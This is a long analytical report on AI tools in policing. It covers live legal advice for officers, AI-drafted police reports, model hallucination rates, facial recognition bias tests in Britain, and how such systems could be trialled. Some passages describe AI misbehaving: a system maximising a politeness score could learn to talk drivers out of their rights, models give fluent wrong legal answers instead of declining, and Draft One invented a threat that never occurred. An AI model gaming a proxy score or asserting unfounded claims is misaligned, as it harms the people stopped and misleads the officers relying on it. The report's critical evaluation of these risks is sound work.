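A live system would also work from poorer transcripts than the researchers had. In Oakland, professional transcribers typed up the speech while watching the video, and labelled who was speaking. PROBabLE Futures' *LLM Evaluation* (2026), a British policy brief, quotes a specialist who says that regional accents, shouting, whispering, background noise and several people talking at once make automatic transcription of police recordings worse. Officers most need good advice during tense stops, but those stops may have all of these problems, so their transcripts are likely to be the least accurate.

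To find out whether prompts help, a force would have to switch them on for randomly chosen shifts and off for others. It should ask drivers afterwards if they understood why the officer had stopped them and whether they were free to refuse a search. If the trial measures only the officers' wording, it will show only that officers can repeat the prompts.

### Training and feedback after the shift

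Officers can change how they speak. *Leveraging body-worn camera footage to assess the effects of training* (Camp, Voigt and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 615 stops to study a course for Oakland officers that partly covered respectful communication in traffic stops. After the course, officers more often gave a reason for the stop, offered reassurance and showed concern for the driver's safety. The evidence that the course caused these changes is moderate, because only 36 percent of the department's officers attended the session originally assigned to them (University of Michigan Institute for Social Research, *Body camera footage reveals benefits of police training*). The sample was also too small to establish whether Black drivers benefited as much as white drivers.

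Truleo, an American company, sells software that reviews body-camera recordings and reports on how professionally officers behaved. Researchers at the University of South Carolina tested it with 220 officers in Aurora, Colorado, over six months and with 180 deputies in Richland County, South Carolina. Stirm Group's press release, *Study*, says the software "drastically reduces" unprofessional behaviour, but the trial results were more mixed. Officers in Aurora, where the police were under a court-enforced reform agreement, had fewer encounters that the software rated as substandard. Deputies in Richland County instead had more highly professional encounters.

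Officers in these trials knew that software would review their recordings, which may have improved their behaviour more than any particular piece of feedback did. Live prompts would not necessarily have the same effect. The software's own scores are also a weak measure of whether it works. Arnold Ventures' *A process and outcome evaluation of automated body worn camera review technology* describes a randomised trial in Arizona whose outcomes include Truleo's scores for professionalism and risk. If officers learn which phrases score well, their scores can rise even if drivers notice no difference. The Arizona researchers also planned to count complaints and uses of force, which are better tests because Truleo doesn't produce them.

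### When a politeness score becomes the target

A politeness score is a measurable stand-in for respectful treatment. It can be useful for choosing which recordings a supervisor should watch, but using it as the goal for a system that tells officers what to say can reward the wrong behaviour.

Consider two ways of raising a search with a driver who is free to refuse:

- "Sorry to bother you, sir. Would you mind if I took a quick look in the back? It's no big deal."
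- "I'd need your permission to search the car. You can say no, and then I won't."

The first has an apology, a title and a reassurance, all of which raise the score in the Oakland model. It would probably score much higher than the second, but only the second makes clear that the driver has a choice. The courtesy in the first makes the request sound trivial and refusing it feel rude. A system that learned to maximise the score could therefore become good at persuading people to give up their rights while its ratings improved.

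Voigt and colleagues included the command "hands on the wheel" among the features that may make drivers feel disrespected, and checked that their findings held without it. Including it is sensible in research on thousands of remarks, but a live system that discouraged the phrase could endanger an officer in the few stops where it is necessary.

According to the manufacturer's description in Police Magazine, Truleo's professionalism model checks for empathy, gratitude, "sir" and "ma'am", explanations and questions. If every question counts, an officer who stops a driver for a broken light could get credit for asking where she has been, who her passenger is and whether there is anything in the boot, though none of these questions concerns the light. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent testing of the claimed benefits.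 For live advice, that testing should include what happened to the driver: how long the stop lasted, whether the officer gave a reason, and whether any consent was informed.

### What AI-drafted reports reveal

Axon's Draft One is the most widely studied product that applies a language model to police encounters. It transcribes body-camera audio and drafts a report for the officer to edit and approve. Axon advertised that the product would cut report-writing time by 82 percent.

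In the first randomised trial of AI report-writing software, *No Man's Hand* (2024), University of South Carolina researchers compared 755 reports by 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Officers who had the software were no faster, but about half of them believed that it saved time, according to Ian Adams, one of the researchers, in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). A force that judges live advice by asking officers whether it helps could make the same mistake. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the report-writing tool Draft One after three months because checking its drafts used up the time it had saved.

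In the May 2026 follow-up, which tested report quality, Adams and his colleagues gave 92 supervisors 80 reports from the trial, 20 of them AI-drafted. The supervisors had an average of almost 22 years' experience approving reports. They could not tell which reports had involved AI, but they rated the AI-drafted ones lower for accuracy. Adams, quoted by the ACLU, described the drop as roughly from the 50th to the 36th percentile.

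This finding calls for caution because the supervisors judged how accurate the reports seemed, which may differ from how many errors they contained. They also rated five other qualities. If AI made no difference to any of the six and the ratings were independent, there would still be about a 26 percent chance that at least one difference would pass the usual test of statistical significance. However, all six ratings were lower for the AI-drafted reports.

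The supervisors' approvals are more worrying for live advice. They rated the AI-drafted reports as less complete, which makes sense because Draft One works only from audio, but approved them as often as the others, about 22 percent of the time. These were experienced people working at a desk, and an officer reading a suggestion during an argument will probably be less likely to notice a weakness or act on it.

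Errors that sound plausible are the hardest to catch. Techdirt describes a report tool that mistook a film's soundtrack for events at the scene, an error any officer who was there would notice. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a subtler one. In a test on an old case, Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden gun had threatened a woman's life, although she said on the recording that there had been no threats. An officer found the mistake by checking the recording. If glasses displayed the same sentence to an officer at the door, it would work like the false dispatch messages that led officers to shoot in Taylor's simulator.

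### How often models guess

A language model can produce a fluent answer whether or not it knows the law. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It calls this share the "hallucination rate". The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives the others.

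The last column of the table supposes that officers ask 100 legal questions and that every model answers 80 of them correctly.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among the other 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 1 |

An officer using the first model would get 92 answers, about one in eight of them wrong. With the last model, only about one in 80 answers would be wrong, but the officer would have to call the control room 19 times. For an arrest or a search, those calls are well worth making.

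Real models also differ in how many questions they answer correctly, so the one with the lowest hallucination rate is not necessarily the best choice. The firm's questions were not about police powers either, and a model that can look up the relevant law should guess less. A buyer therefore has to measure both correct and wrong answers to questions about local law, using the exact model version that officers will have. Models change every few months, and in a routine update a supplier could replace a cautious model with one that guesses more often.

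### Rules for live advice

The figures in these requirements are placeholders.

| Rule | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cite the rule relied on | Every legal answer shows the section, the state or country, and the date a lawyer last checked it. One tap opens the text | Ask about repealed laws and laws from a neighbouring state |
| Stay silent when unsure | If the approved library has no answer, the device shows "No rule found. Call the control room" at least 98 percent of the time | Ask 500 questions that the library cannot answer, including some about invented laws |
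| Keep quiet during physical danger | Advice stops within one second when the officer draws a weapon, runs or presses mute, and stays off until the officer turns it back on | Stage a struggle halfway through a prompt |
| Never press for consent or a confession | The device never suggests asking for a consent search, and never offers wording to obtain one or to get a confession | Have testers ask for such help in 100 different ways |
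| Put the person's rights first | If someone asks to leave, refuses a search or asks for a lawyer, the device shows the rule that protects them and no way around it | Act out each request in several languages |

Except in translation, the safest design lets the model choose only from messages that lawyers have approved. The police force can then read every possible message before buying the system. A citation alone is weak protection, because a model can cite a real law that is irrelevant to the question. Showing the text of the law lets the officer catch some of those errors.

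The silence rule needs one exception, for the cancelled threat alerts described in the previous section. Sensors will miss some dangerous moments, such as when someone grabs an officer who is standing still, so the mute button has to work by touch. Even good advice takes some of the officer's attention away from the person in front of them.

Police may object most to the rule on consent. American officers may lawfully ask to search a car, and under Schneckloth v. Bustamonte (1973) they don't have to tell the driver that he can refuse. The rule still lets officers ask in their own words, but it prevents a force from giving every officer an AI that is expert at persuasion when the person being asked has no adviser. Some drivers with drugs in the car who might have agreed to a search under pressure will go free, but that is true of any real right to refuse. Local law can be stricter. In New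 Jersey, since State v. Carty (2002), police need reasonable suspicion before they ask to search a car they have stopped.

Officers should use the device to translate only directions, names and requests for documents. For consent, warnings about rights or questions about a crime, they should use a human interpreter, by phone if necessary.

### One traffic stop

Suppose an American officer stops a woman at night because one of her brake lights is out. She is from Colombia and speaks little English.

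| Moment | Bad prompt | Good prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The officer opens the car door | "Be firm. High-crime area" | "Give the reason for the stop first" |
| He asks whether one broken light is an offence | "Yes. Issue a ticket" | The text of the state's law, with its section number and date |
| The driver says she is carrying her mother's "droga" | "She has drugs in the car" | "'Droga' can mean medicine or illegal drugs. Ask which" |
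| Her licence and insurance are valid | "She seems nervous. Ask to look in the boot" | "Checks complete. Finish the stop" |
| She asks whether she can go | "Keep her talking" | "Once the stop is finished, she may leave unless you have reasonable suspicion of a crime" |
| A lorry swerves towards them | "Try a calmer tone" | Nothing |

The translation is the most dangerous step. In Colombia "droga" is an everyday word for medicine, so the bad prompt gives only one possible translation, and it implies the driver committed a crime. The officer can't hear the ambiguity, so he might believe that she has confessed, search the car on that basis and treat her protests as lies. The good prompt requires one more question, and if her answer still suggests a crime, he should bring in an interpreter before he relies on it.

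The prompt to finish the stop reflects Rodriguez v. United States (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that police may not extend a traffic stop beyond the time its purpose requires unless they have reasonable suspicion of something else. Nervousness is weak evidence here, since Rho's listeners heard the first few words of many stops and expected trouble, but those stops ended without force.

If the officer follows the good prompts, the driver learns why he stopped her, explains the medicine and leaves with a warning or a ticket. If he follows the bad ones, he may search her car because of a mistranslated word, in a stop that may have had no legal basis. Each bad prompt would look reasonable on its own in a log, so a reviewer has to read them in order, with the recording, to see how they led to the search.

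## Testing for bias and correcting it

The error rates in the earlier calculations are averages over everyone who passes a camera. A buyer also needs to know which people the system wrongly flags, and testing the software shows only part of this.

### Four sources of unequal harm

The software may confuse the faces of one group more often than those of another. The watchlist may hold a disproportionate number of people from that group. Officers may scan some neighbourhoods, or some people, more than others. After an alert, they may treat people differently, for example by questioning one man for half an hour but letting another go after a look at the photographs.

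Camera locations and officers' decisions can produce very unequal results even when the software's error rates are the same for every group. In the invented city below, 20 percent of residents are Black, but the police put their cameras where Black people account for 60 percent of the passes by a camera. Officers also stop a larger share of the Black people whom the software wrongly flags than of the other people it wrongly flags.

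| | Black people | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of residents | 20% | 80% |
| Passes | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| FPIR | 1 in 14,700 | 1 in 14,700 |
| False alerts | 20.4 | 13.6 |
| Share of false alerts that lead to a stop | 75% | 50% |
| False stops | 15.3 | 6.8 |

Black people face 69 percent of the false stops. A Black resident's risk of a false stop is nine times that of other residents. The camera locations multiply the risk by six and the officers' decisions multiply it by another 1.5, so the system would still meet a requirement for equal error rates.

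The demographic makeup of the watchlist can change the error rates. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of software made by Cognitec, found that most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the image. A Black passer-by is therefore most likely to be falsely matched with a Black person on the list. If false matches happened only within groups, then with the same software, raising the Black share of a 7,000-image list from 20 to 50 percent would make the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for Black passers-by 2.5 times as high.

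Police usually build watchlists from custody photographs, so a group they arrested too often in the past will appear on more lists now. Computer Weekly cites a 2021 paper by Fussey, Davies and Innes, who argued that such lists direct police attention towards "the usual suspects".

### Fairness measures that conflict

A buyer who asks for a "fair" system has to specify what should be equal. An equal FPIR gives innocent passers-by in every group the same risk of a wrong alert. An equal TPIR gives listed people in every group the same chance of being found. Equal alert precision means an alert is equally likely to be correct for every group. Equal false stops per resident also depends on where the cameras are and how officers behave.

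Software that makes mistakes usually cannot satisfy all of these criteria at once. Suppose it has the same TPIR and FPIR for two groups, but 1 pass in 5,000 is by a listed person in one group and 1 in 50,000 in the other. As in the earlier example, about 72 percent of alerts are right for the first group and 21 percent for the second. To equalise precision, the force would have to use different thresholds for the two groups, and then the error rates would differ.

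For innocent people, FPIR and false stops per resident matter most, so both need limits for each group. A difference in TPIR between groups is harder to judge because its effect depends on the list. If the software finds Black people more easily, a warrant list will lead to more arrests of Black suspects than of equally wanted white suspects, while a list of missing children will help police find Black children sooner.

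### What the Corsight test found by group

In the 2026 Corsight test, the National Physical Laboratory also compared error rates by sex, age and ethnicity. At threshold 55, the TPIR ranged from 86 percent for white men to 94 percent for Black men. The differences in TPIR and FPIR at this threshold were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them. At threshold 50, the differences in FPIR were significant.

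The finding at 55 is weak because the software wrongly flagged only three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. Each volunteer walked past about ten times, and the published averages imply that the woman alone caused five of the seven false alerts. If the software flagged her in about half of her passes, those alerts show that she resembles a face on the list, but they are weak evidence about other Black women.

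Three flagged people are too few to show much about bias. Black volunteers made up 28 percent of the 401 participants. If the software had no bias, at least two of any three people flagged would be Black about 19 percent of the time, so this result is unremarkable. All three would be Black about 2 percent of the time, and only that result would have been statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the software were four times as likely to flag a Black person as anyone else, all three would be Black in only about 22 percent of such tests, so a test this size would miss a fourfold bias nearly four times in five.

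The results at lower thresholds are more informative. The averages imply that Black volunteers received 39 of the 48 false alerts at threshold 45, 19 of the 21 at 50, and six of the seven at 55. The same software produced all of these results, and nothing suggests that the bias disappears between 50 and 55. More likely, false alerts became too rare for the test to detect the bias.

The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A buyer should not copy this rule, because a supplier that recruits fewer volunteers is less likely to find a significant difference and so more likely to pass. The laboratory also accepts a significant difference if it has little practical effect. The College of Policing's limit for FPIR is 1 in 1,000. At threshold 50, Black women's estimated FPIR is about 1 in 375 with 18,000 images, which fails, and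 about 1 in 3,700 with 1,800 images, which passes, although their relative disadvantage is the same in both cases.

A better requirement puts the burden of proof on the supplier: "With a watchlist of the size and composition that the force will use, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for every group's FPIR is below 1 in 10,000." The 1 in 10,000 limit is a placeholder. A small test fails this requirement because its confidence interval is too wide.

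The composition matters because the test list was artificial, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. In the national arrest figures that the laboratory used for its Cognitec test, Black women account for about 1 percent of arrests and white men for 69 percent. A list with those proportions would contain far fewer faces similar to a Black woman's than the test list did, and about four times as many similar to a white man's.

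### The Cognitec and Idemia tests

The National Physical Laboratory had tested two other products in 2025 with the same volunteers, but with still photographs instead of street video. One was the Cognitec software, which police across the United Kingdom use to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the other, which the Home Office has chosen for a new national service.

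The table gives the FPIR for each group with about 180,000 reference images. Thresholds can't be compared between products.

| Software and threshold | Everyone | Asian | Black women | Black men | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsight 45 | 1.20% | 0.71% | 5.02% | 1.76% | 0.12% |
| Corsight 50 | 0.52% | 0.20% | 2.67% | 0.59% | 0.00% |
| Corsight 55 | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.83% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| Corsight 63 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
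| Cognitec 0.80 | 2.7% | 4.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Cognitec 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cognitec 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Idemia 2010 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 9.1% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Idemia 2343 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Idemia 3052 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Black women had the highest false match rate with all three products at every threshold that produced false matches. The differences by ethnicity were significant for Cognitec at a threshold of 0.80 but not for Idemia at a threshold of 2010. People in their twenties had higher false match rates than people over 41 with every product.

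At 0.90, the Cognitec software made no false matches, but it missed people in some groups more often than others. It found 98 percent of Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91 percent of white volunteers and 87 percent of Black volunteers. Its lowest rate was 83 percent, for Black men, whom the Corsight software found most easily. A force therefore can't assume that a bias in one product exists in another, or even that both products favor the same groups.

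The Cognitec test also shows that who is falsely matched depends heavily on whom the police search for. In a search after a crime, a false match harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect. At a low threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 percent of the wrong top candidates when the laboratory gave each group equal weight in the search photographs, but 9 percent when it weighted the photographs to match arrest numbers.

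The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec results acknowledges that the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The department bought replacement software and asked the police inspectorate for an inspection, and police reissued their training. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite regular meetings. The police were also running an old version of the software, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes Cognitec as saying that later upgrades have greatly reduced bias.

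Idemia's results were the best of the three. With the threshold anywhere between 3052 and 3981, the software made no errors in 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. It also made none on photographs taken with a smartphone to imitate an officer's search. These results are good evidence of how the software would perform in a phone search of somebody standing still, which the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test mentions as a possible national service. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in glasses, because the photographers retook any picture that was blurred or showed closed eyes.

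Even for phones, the size of the database could matter. Zero false matches in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 1,300, if the searches are independent. That rate would rise to roughly 8 percent of searches against a database of 19 million images, about 100 times as many as in the test. Nobody knows how evenly those false matches would be distributed across demographic groups.

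### Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London

Eight of the ten people the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. According to the BBC, the force said that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was "not statistically significant".

Whether that is right depends on a number missing from the reply: the share of Black people among everyone the cameras scanned. If that share is p, and every innocent passer-by is equally likely to set off an alert, then:

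Chance that 8 or more of 10 are Black = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

| Share of the people scanned who were Black | Chance that 8 or more of 10 false alerts flag Black people |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 17% |

By the usual 5 percent test, the result is significant unless about half or more of the people scanned were Black. The sample of only ten does not support the force's claim, because a small sample makes a real bias hard to detect and the formula already allows for sample size.

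The closest thing to a baseline is in the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), which presents research by a Green Party member who wants the police to stop using live facial recognition. The research found that more than half of the deployments in 2024 took place in areas with above-average Black populations. Its three examples are Thornton Heath (40 percent Black), Northumberland Park (36 percent) and Deptford High Street (34 percent). Even if all ten false alerts had come from areas with Thornton Heath's population mix, the probability of eight or more involving Black people by chance would be only about 1 percent.

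But these are shares of residents, and the people on a shopping street may live elsewhere. They also cover selected sites and a slightly different period. So the ten alerts are good reason to suspect a disparity, but they can't show how large it is.

The figures can't establish the cause of the disparity either. The software may have misidentified Black faces more often, or the watchlist may have contained more Black faces for it to match. To distinguish these explanations, the force would need the ethnicity of the people scanned at each site and of the people on each day's list. Neither the BBC's account nor Garbett's figures include this data, and there is no sign that the force recorded the ethnicity of passers-by.

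Staff could watch short, randomly chosen stretches of video and note the apparent ethnicity of 1,000 passers-by, without using software that classifies everyone by race. This would give each group's share to within about three percentage points. Observers will sometimes be wrong about ethnicity, so two people should code the same clips. They should do this before the force deletes the video, and keep only the totals.

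### The pause in Essex

Essex Police, a force east of London, has used the Corsight software since August 2024. The force paused live deployments on 26 August 2025. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the officer who authorises the deployments, links the pause to three false alerts in nine days. The force's later explanation, *Algorithm Performance, Testing and Threshold Setting* (Essex Police, 2026), links it to a study the force had commissioned from the University of Cambridge.

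In February 2025 the Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were running. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants who were on the watchlist than others, and that it identified men more often than women. According to Jennings, it identified about ten more Black people than white people for every 100 of each who passed.

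The study also produced six false alerts, four of them for Black people. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers as saying that Black people accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations (23.8 percent) and that the imbalance was unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the six alerts were independent, the probability of four or more being for Black people by chance was about 3 percent. The researchers called the result "suggestive rather than conclusive", which is fair given that there were only six alerts.

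The force's documents are less careful. Jennings reports that there is no disparity in incorrect identifications, and the later explanation claims that neither study found evidence that the software disproportionately misidentifies people. The Cambridge researchers had described weak evidence that it does.

The studies also differ on accuracy. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system found 50.7 percent of the listed people in Chelmsford at threshold 55, compared with 89 percent in the laboratory's test. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the county's data ethics committee advised the force not to ignore either result and to ask both research teams together why they differed. That was good advice, because a system that misses about half the listed people in the street is working in conditions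 the laboratory's videos do not represent.

Choosing the threshold then meant trading one kind of fairness against another. According to the Essex Police web page on facial recognition, the Cambridge researchers suggested going below 55. Based on the laboratory's results, lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 would narrow the gap in TPIR between Black and white men from eight points to five, but it would raise the FPIR for Black women to six times its previous level. The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against going below 50 except in unusual cases. He also advised against going above 55, because the system would miss a larger number of dangerous offenders. Essex kept the threshold at 55.

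Corsight changed its software and told the force that the disparity had fallen. Deployments resumed in April 2026, and Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the company's announcement that 353,000 scans had since produced no false match. This is encouraging about false alerts overall, but with none to compare, it gives no evidence on whether the rates are equal across groups. It also does not measure the difference between groups in how often the software finds people on the watchlist.

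Essex also reviewed what happened after earlier alerts and found no disparity in stops or arrests. It does not routinely record the demographics of its watchlists, because it chooses people using crime data and intelligence. But those data reflect past policing, so a force that does not record ethnicity can't tell whether its watchlists repeat past bias.

According to Computer Weekly, the force's earlier equality assessment relied in part on a test of a different algorithm. A buyer should accept bias results only for the exact version of the software that officers will use.

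### Dark streets and poor photographs

Jennings acknowledges that shadows, low light and the depth of skin pigmentation can all affect the software. One plausible reason is that a camera sets its exposure for the whole scene, so a dark-skinned face in front of a bright shop window at night may show too little detail to match. It is not yet known how large this effect is for current products on police body cameras.

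The published tests do not settle this question because they mostly used good images. The laboratory recorded its street videos on sunny days, and more of the Black volunteers attended on the day with the best overall results, so some of their apparent advantage in TPIR may come from that day's conditions. Jennings also cites a 2022 test by the US Department of Homeland Security in which the Corsight software correctly identified more than 99.3 percent of people in every skin tone group, across cameras of varying quality. That is a strong result for finding people on a list, but it does not cover false alerts, and the test compared systems for busy checkpoints, not cameras worn by officers at night.

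There is better evidence on poor reference photographs, from the four false alerts that Essex recorded in about 2.6 million scans:

| Date | Reference photograph | Would a minimum image size have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2024 | A thumbnail uploaded instead of the original | Yes |
| 18 August 2025 | A file of only 1.9 kB | Yes |
| 23 August 2025 | A 9 kB file that Jennings calls reasonable. Match score 55.19 | Perhaps |
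| 26 August 2025 | A 216 kB side view of a missing child. Match score 75.46 | No |

The force's web page attributes all four to poor-quality images. The assessment clearly supports this for two of them. In the last case the file was large, and staff who looked at both pictures found the two people very similar. Essex now rejects reference photographs in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide, and the software ignores passing faces below 60 pixels, a limit raised from 50. Neither limit would exclude a large, sharp picture of someone in profile, so a force also needs a rule on the angle of the face.

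A buyer should have the supplier repeat the bias test at dusk, at night under street lamps, and with the light behind the person. Each condition should include enough people of each skin tone. If the software rejects dark images more often for one group, the force should count these rejections as misses, because the match results leave them out.

### Which remedy addresses which harm

| Remedy | What it changes | What remains |
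|---|---|---|
| Higher match threshold | The software's false alerts | More misses, perhaps unevenly spread, and the same cameras, list and officers |
| Better reference photographs | Errors caused by poor images | True lookalikes |
| Smaller watchlist | The number of false alerts, and who is on the list if the force removes the right entries | The software's bias between groups |
| Limits on where officers scan | Who is exposed | The software's bias, and how officers treat people |
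| No use | All the harm that the system adds | Biased stops that officers make without it |

Raising the threshold is the quickest remedy for biased software, and at 63 the Corsight test had no false alerts for any group. But at that threshold the system missed 20 percent of passes by listed white men and 13 percent by listed Black men. A higher threshold also doesn't help with close lookalikes. The match with the missing child in Essex scored 75, so a threshold of 63 would still have produced an alert.

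Halving the watchlist at random halves the false alerts for every group but leaves the ratio between groups unchanged. Removing old warrants for minor offences could do more, because racial disparities are large in those records. It is one of the few changes a force can make to reduce both the software's errors and the unfairness of its list.

Limiting where police put cameras is the most direct way to reduce unequal exposure. If passes by the cameras in the invented city matched the racial makeup of its population, Black people would receive about seven of the 34 false alerts instead of 20. Police can reasonably object that they put cameras where wanted people are likely to be, and that residents of those areas are often the victims of the crimes. The force should therefore compare sites by correct alerts per false alert, and stop using those where the benefit doesn't justify the burden.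 Essex Police's procedure of April 2026 already requires, for each location, written reasons that an outsider could evaluate.

Such limits are much harder to apply to glasses and phones, because the officer chooses whom to look at. Even perfect software will mostly scan young Black men if those are the people officers mostly choose to scan. The device should make the officer record a reason before each search, and the force should compare searches by ethnicity, including those that found no match.

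None of the partial remedies changes what officers do after an alert. The force has to check separately whether officers stop wrongly flagged people from some groups more often, or hold them for longer. Essex's review of outcomes is the right kind of check, but four false alerts are far too few to show how officers treat innocent people. Rehearsals with volunteers would produce more cases without harming anyone.

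Only giving up the system removes every harm it adds, and regulators have forced a private company to do this. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Federal regulators banned it from doing so for five years, partly because false alerts were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. For police, the case for stopping is strongest where the benefits are also small. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) argues that the cameras there lead mainly to arrests for theft, not violent crime. A force that cannot bring every group's false alerts below its limit should not use the system for offences like theft.

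### Separate thresholds for each ethnic group

Setting a different threshold for each group can narrow the gap between their false alert rates. In the Corsight test, a common threshold of 45 would have produced false alert rates of 5.02 percent for Black women and 0.12 percent for white people. Raising the threshold to 60 for Black women alone would have cut their rate to 0.33 percent. Supporters can argue that a single threshold is not neutral if the same score means different things for different groups.

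To apply a separate threshold to each ethnic group, the system would first have to decide the ethnicity of everyone who walked past. This would require a second piece of software, which could also make mistakes, and would use sensitive data in a new way on people whom the police have no reason to suspect. The categories are also too crude. With the Cognitec software at a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men, so one threshold for all Black people would suit neither group. Many people, including some of the laboratory's volunteers, belong to none of the three groups it compared.

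Using different thresholds for different groups may also be unlawful. A white man flagged with a score of 50 could complain that the police would have ignored a Black woman with the same score. In Britain that could be direct race discrimination, which a public body cannot normally justify, and American courts examine any official racial classification very strictly. Equal false alert rates would also mean unequal miss rates. With those two thresholds, the system would find 85 percent of listed Black women and 92 percent of listed white people.

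A single threshold strict enough for the group with the most false alerts avoids classifying passers-by by ethnicity, but the system would miss more people in every group. The force could also set a separate threshold for each reference photograph. Before loading a photograph, staff would compare it with many faces known to belong to other people, and raise its threshold if it produced too many high scores. Essex's procedure already lets staff consider adjusting the threshold for a particular image. Photographs of Black women might still end up with higher thresholds on average, so the force would have to check whether it was missing more Black women on the watchlist. But each threshold would depend on how that photograph performed, so the force would not need to classify passers-by by ethnicity.

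## Testing the system before officers rely on it

A police force can check most of the requirements in the earlier sections before any officer acts on an alert. It should begin with tests that put nobody at risk, such as running the system on recordings, because a fault that goes unnoticed until the system is used on patrol may lead officers to wrongly detain someone overnight.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Condition for going on |
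|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded video | How often the software finds listed people and flags others | Delays, lost connections, what officers do | One threshold meets the limits on misses and on false alerts, for every group |
| Staged encounters | Whether the device works in the street, from camera to message | What officers do when they feel in danger | Results are close to those from the recordings |
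| Simulator trial | How alerts change officers' decisions, including whether to draw a gun | How often alerts will be right on patrol | False and cancelled alerts cause little or no extra wrongful force |
| Silent-mode field trial | How many alerts real streets produce, and how many are right | Officers' reactions | Most alerts are right |
| Limited live trial | Whether officers find more people than they would without the system | Very rare harms | A measurable benefit and no serious harm |

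The simulator trial needs only mock alerts, so a force can run it while engineers are still testing the matching software.

### Recorded video with known identities

The recordings should come from cameras worn by walking officers and should include volunteers whose identities the testers know. Testers cannot tell whether an alert is right unless they know who the person is, which is why the National Physical Laboratory left members of the public out of its Corsight results.

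Recordings are especially useful because testers can reuse them. The laboratory first used its 2022 street videos to test NEC's software, and four years later tested Corsight's on the same videos. A buyer can compare two products on the same faces in the same light, and repeat the test after every software update. The supplier must never get the recordings, because it could tune its software to them.

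Each type of search needs its own test. The original study, by the National Physical Laboratory (2023), tested live, retrospective and operator-initiated searches separately. Testers should also use half the volunteers to choose the match threshold and the other half to measure the error rates. If they use everyone for both, the threshold will suit those particular faces and the measured error rates will be too low.

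Good results on recordings or benchmarks don't guarantee that a system will perform well in use. Police in London and South Wales knew from American benchmark tests that their algorithm performed well, but they still wanted to know how it would perform in operation, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that University of Essex researchers who followed six of the Metropolitan Police's live trials found that only eight of 42 matches were correct. The force strongly criticised the findings. The figure measures the share of alerts that were correct, which depends on the crowd as well as the software.

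### How many passes a rare error needs

False alerts are so rare that a small test will often produce none, whether the software is excellent or merely adequate. Suppose the true false positive identification rate is p. The chance of seeing no false alert in n independent passes is:

(1 − p)^n

If this chance is below 5 percent, testers can reasonably rule out a rate as high as p. Setting the chance to 5 percent gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p. So if n passes produce no false alert, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ n.

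To show that a system's false alert rate is below 1 in 14,700, the limit in the earlier worked example, testers need about 44,000 passes (3 × 14,700) with no false alerts. If there are some false alerts, the system may still meet the limit, but testers need more passes to show it.

| False alerts in the test | Passes needed to show a rate below 1 in 14,700 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44,000 |
| 1 | 70,000 |
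| 2 | 93,000 |
| 3 | 114,000 |

The testers have to decide in advance how many times to run the test. If they can keep running it until the results look good, a system that should fail gets several chances to pass.

Good products would also often fail the shortest test, which allows no false alerts in 44,000 passes. A system with half the permitted error rate would fail it 78 percent of the time. The same system would fail 54 percent of the time in a test of 114,000 passes that allows up to three false alerts. A supplier confident in its software should therefore prefer the longer test.

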